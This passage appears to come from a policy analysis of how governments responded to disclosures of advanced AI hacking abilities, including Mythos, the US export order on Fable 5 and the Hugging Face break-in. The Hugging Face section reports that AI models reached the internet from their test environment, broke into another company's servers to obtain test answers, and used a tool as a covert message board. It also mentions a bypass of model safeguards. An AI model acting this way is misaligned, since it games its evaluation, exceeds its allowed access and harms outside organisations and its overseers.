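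The British government could check more because its AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview directly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. Anthropic doesn't officially offer its models in China, so the Chinese government had to rely on what the company, its partners and the British published, plus anything Chinese spies could find.

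### How large was the leap?

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, separates finding flaws in software from exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead.

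The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so its partners may have found more flaws because they searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

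A seven-month lead over a trend also isn't necessarily a seven-month lead over China. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* cites estimates that GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, was about as good at hacking as American models released four to seven months earlier. Those American models were weaker than Mythos Preview, so China was further behind Mythos Preview than that, but Chinese leaders could still reasonably hope to catch up.

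### How China and America's allies reacted

Few Chinese commentators openly doubted the announcement, according to *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions from the newsletter ChinaTalk. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried more about the restricted access. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same software as American ones, but no Chinese security company could join the project. Chinese users would get fixes once they were public, but couldn't use the model to examine their own systems.

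Another Chinese outlet, Founder Park, pointed out that in the longer term, if leading companies stop selling their best models, developers that are behind can no longer learn from those models' answers. Restricting access might therefore protect a lead as well as the public.

The announcement did little to reassure Beijing. Anthropic presented the project as defensive, but also wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. A Chinese official could conclude that a company with a new way of breaking into computers was arguing that China should stay behind.

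China's most senior public response came in September. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen warned of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure but didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China. By late June, Chinese security companies and state universities were already building teams of AI agents and human specialists to counter attacks by AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026).

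Chinese officials also seem to have wanted to talk. The Next Web reported in August that they were seeking a "win-win" tone at AI talks before Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), a senior figure at a Chinese state-backed think tank warns that the breakthrough may intensify competition between countries and presents China as a constructive force.

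It is unclear how much of this was due to Mythos. On 2 March, five weeks before the announcement, China Daily (2026) reported that Beijing had protested over reports that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to help find cyberattack targets in China's power system. Chinese security companies already had reason to prepare for AI hacking. Chen's article also complained about American export controls and AI-generated political rumours. The announcement may have given Chinese officials a specific name for a danger they already feared.

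America's allies, unlike China, could ask for the model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes panic among foreign governments and businesses that wanted Mythos to help secure their software. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that the most advanced AI could change cyber operations within months. Martin notes that reports of software flaws then reached record levels, but that cyberattacks had not risen to match by September.

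### Why Washington withdrew two models

The US government first responded to Mythos by working with Anthropic. By Herrera and Nolan's account, the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to get access. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency soon pressed for emergency export controls.

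On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to selected partners. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

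Lutnick's letter said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter. The letter didn't include evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards.

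In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau. He told them that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). The public can't check that evaluation.

The government may have had other motives. It was already fighting Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An unnamed official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with Fable, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that nobody had explained why the order singled out Anthropic.

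The order's breadth also fits its stated reason poorly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials grounds for concern about foreign military intelligence, but points out that the rule Lutnick cited concerns specific countries, while the order covered every foreigner, including those on Anthropic's own staff.

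Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how dangerous the discovery was. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's work, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, blocking Fable didn't deny China anything this technique could provide. Officials may still have worried that one weakness in the safeguards meant there were others, and Anthropic thinks perfect safeguards are probably impossible.

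Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. It also promised to give officials expanded early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

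The release of Fable and the report of a way around its safeguards prompted the June order, so it wasn't simply a reaction to April's announcement. But officials had learned from that announcement what they stood to lose if the safeguards failed. The episode also shows that the strongest response to a disclosure can come from the company's own government. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners. After June, an American company with a breakthrough had a strong reason to tell the government before announcing it publicly.

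### The break-in at Hugging Face

A month later, OpenAI disclosed a hacking ability it had not meant to demonstrate. According to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an unknown but sophisticated agent had broken into its servers. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. They had broken in to get the answers to a test of hacking ability, which they were taking with their safeguards deliberately reduced.

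Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it shared its early findings to help defenders and show what AI models could now do. Hugging Face had already revealed the breach, so OpenAI could hide only its own part in it, and an investigation might have exposed that too. OpenAI disclosed its part voluntarily, but otherwise it would probably have come out through a leak or an accusation.

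Hugging Face could examine its own records, but only OpenAI knew what had happened inside its test environment. Within three days, AI executives were demanding more detail (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Thailand's cybersecurity agency, ThaiCERT, relayed OpenAI's later finding that the models had reached more outside organisations than the company had first reported (*OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, 2026).

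In August OpenAI published a technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how the company's agents had turned a software tool into an improvised message board, then used a previously unknown flaw in the tool to reach the internet. OpenAI admitted that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. First accounts of a break-in are often incomplete because investigators are still working, so the revisions to OpenAI's account don't show that it was hiding anything. But they do give a rival government reason to be slow to treat a company's first statement as complete.

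OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed its next release. Anthropic and Meta then said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's openness may have made it harder for the other two to stay silent, as in the earlier example where silence becomes suspicious once most innocent sides provide proof. Anthropic and Meta may also have checked their records for the first time, or expected someone else to expose them.

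Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure of the hack prompted new calls for limits on AI. Other developers may conclude that admitting to such an incident would harm them.

CSIS's *Red Kraken* notes that one day after OpenAI's disclosure, Xi gave a major speech presenting Beijing as the leader of a new global order for AI. The paper offers no evidence that the disclosure influenced the speech, and governments normally prepare major speeches well in advance.

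### When companies must report

Two American states have passed laws that limit AI companies' freedom to stay silent about safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report such incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

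These laws cover accidents and dangers, so a company that quietly builds a much better model and keeps it under control has no incident to report. Even a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count. California's definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer, but nobody reported injuries at Hugging Face. Reports go to state officials, and California exempts those reports from public-records requests, so foreign rivals would learn of an incident only if the state published it or someone leaked it.

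California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could give officials an early hint of a hidden breakthrough like the one in *AI 2027*, though officials would be relying on the company's own assessment.

### Were AlphaGo and DeepSeek Sputnik moments?

People often describe AI announcements as "Sputnik moments", after the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Within a year, an alarmed United States had created NASA and approved large spending on science education. An announcement deserves the comparison only if it surprised a rival government and led to a major effort that would not have happened otherwise.

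In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at the board game Go. It beat China's Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. Anyone who knew the game could judge the moves, and DeepMind published papers on its methods. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's Sputnik moment, pointing to the national plan Beijing published in July 2017 to make China the world leader in AI by 2030.

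The dates weaken this claim. Two months is little time to write a national plan, and Chinese ministries had already published a three-year AI programme in May 2016. Beijing also stopped Chinese broadcasters from showing the match against Ke live, which would be odd if the event was meant to rouse the nation. AlphaGo may have helped officials who already wanted more money for AI to win the argument. South Korea reacted faster, announcing about a trillion won (some $860 million) for AI research within days of Lee's defeat, though it too had already been preparing parts of that plan.

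The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download and test it, so its abilities were easy to verify, but outsiders couldn't verify how many chips DeepSeek had used. The widely repeated training cost of under $6 million covered one run of an earlier model and excluded research. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call.

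Financial markets reacted more dramatically than Washington did. Trump revoked the previous administration's main order on AI safety the day R1 came out, fulfilling a campaign promise. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, the next day, too soon for it to be a response to R1. The administration restricted sales of another Nvidia chip to China in April. But according to Just Security, it said in May that it would scrap a broader set of controls on AI exports because it thought they would hold back American innovation. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices, mainly out of concern about data security. The United States was already racing before R1 came out, though R1 probably strengthened the case for doing so.

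### Comparing the cases with the games

The June order resembles what RAND saw in Two Moonshots. Officials had to judge a technical claim quickly, and the companies best able to advise them had interests of their own. Amazon, which raised the alarm, is a large investor in Anthropic but also competes with it in AI. Participants in Two Moonshots who thought time was short wanted to bypass the usual procedures. In June, according to Herrera and Nolan, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes, and Kessler confirmed that other departments did not review the order.

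The real government chose a different policy from RAND's participants, who often wanted to remove obstacles for American developers. It took a leading company's best models off the market for over two weeks. The company in the scenario had asked for help, whereas Fable was already on sale and officials feared that China would use it. A fairer test would give players a breakthrough that the rival could misuse immediately.

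The Chinese build-up after Mythos fits what facilitators saw in Intelligence Rising, where teams raced after research became public. It fits equally well with Kokotajlo's view that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. China's interest in talks also shows that a rival can prepare to compete and negotiate at the same time, as teams in the game often did.

None of these cases tests whether an announcement would provoke a preventive attack. AlphaGo played a board game. DeepSeek was catching up, so R1 gave the United States no reason to think it would soon be dominated. Mythos comes closest because it had military uses and belonged to the leading country, but no Chinese official is known to have said it could disable China's nuclear weapons or give America a permanent lead. The rival's estimate of a decisive advantage probably stayed below the threshold described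 earlier, and a rival below that threshold should wait whether or not disclosure is dangerous at higher levels.

Four cases are also too few to be reassuring. If each announcement had a one in five chance of provoking an attack, all four would still have passed peacefully about 41 per cent of the time. The number of attacks is uncertain too, because a country that secretly sabotaged a rival's training run would try to make it look like an ordinary fault, and the victim might not want to admit it.
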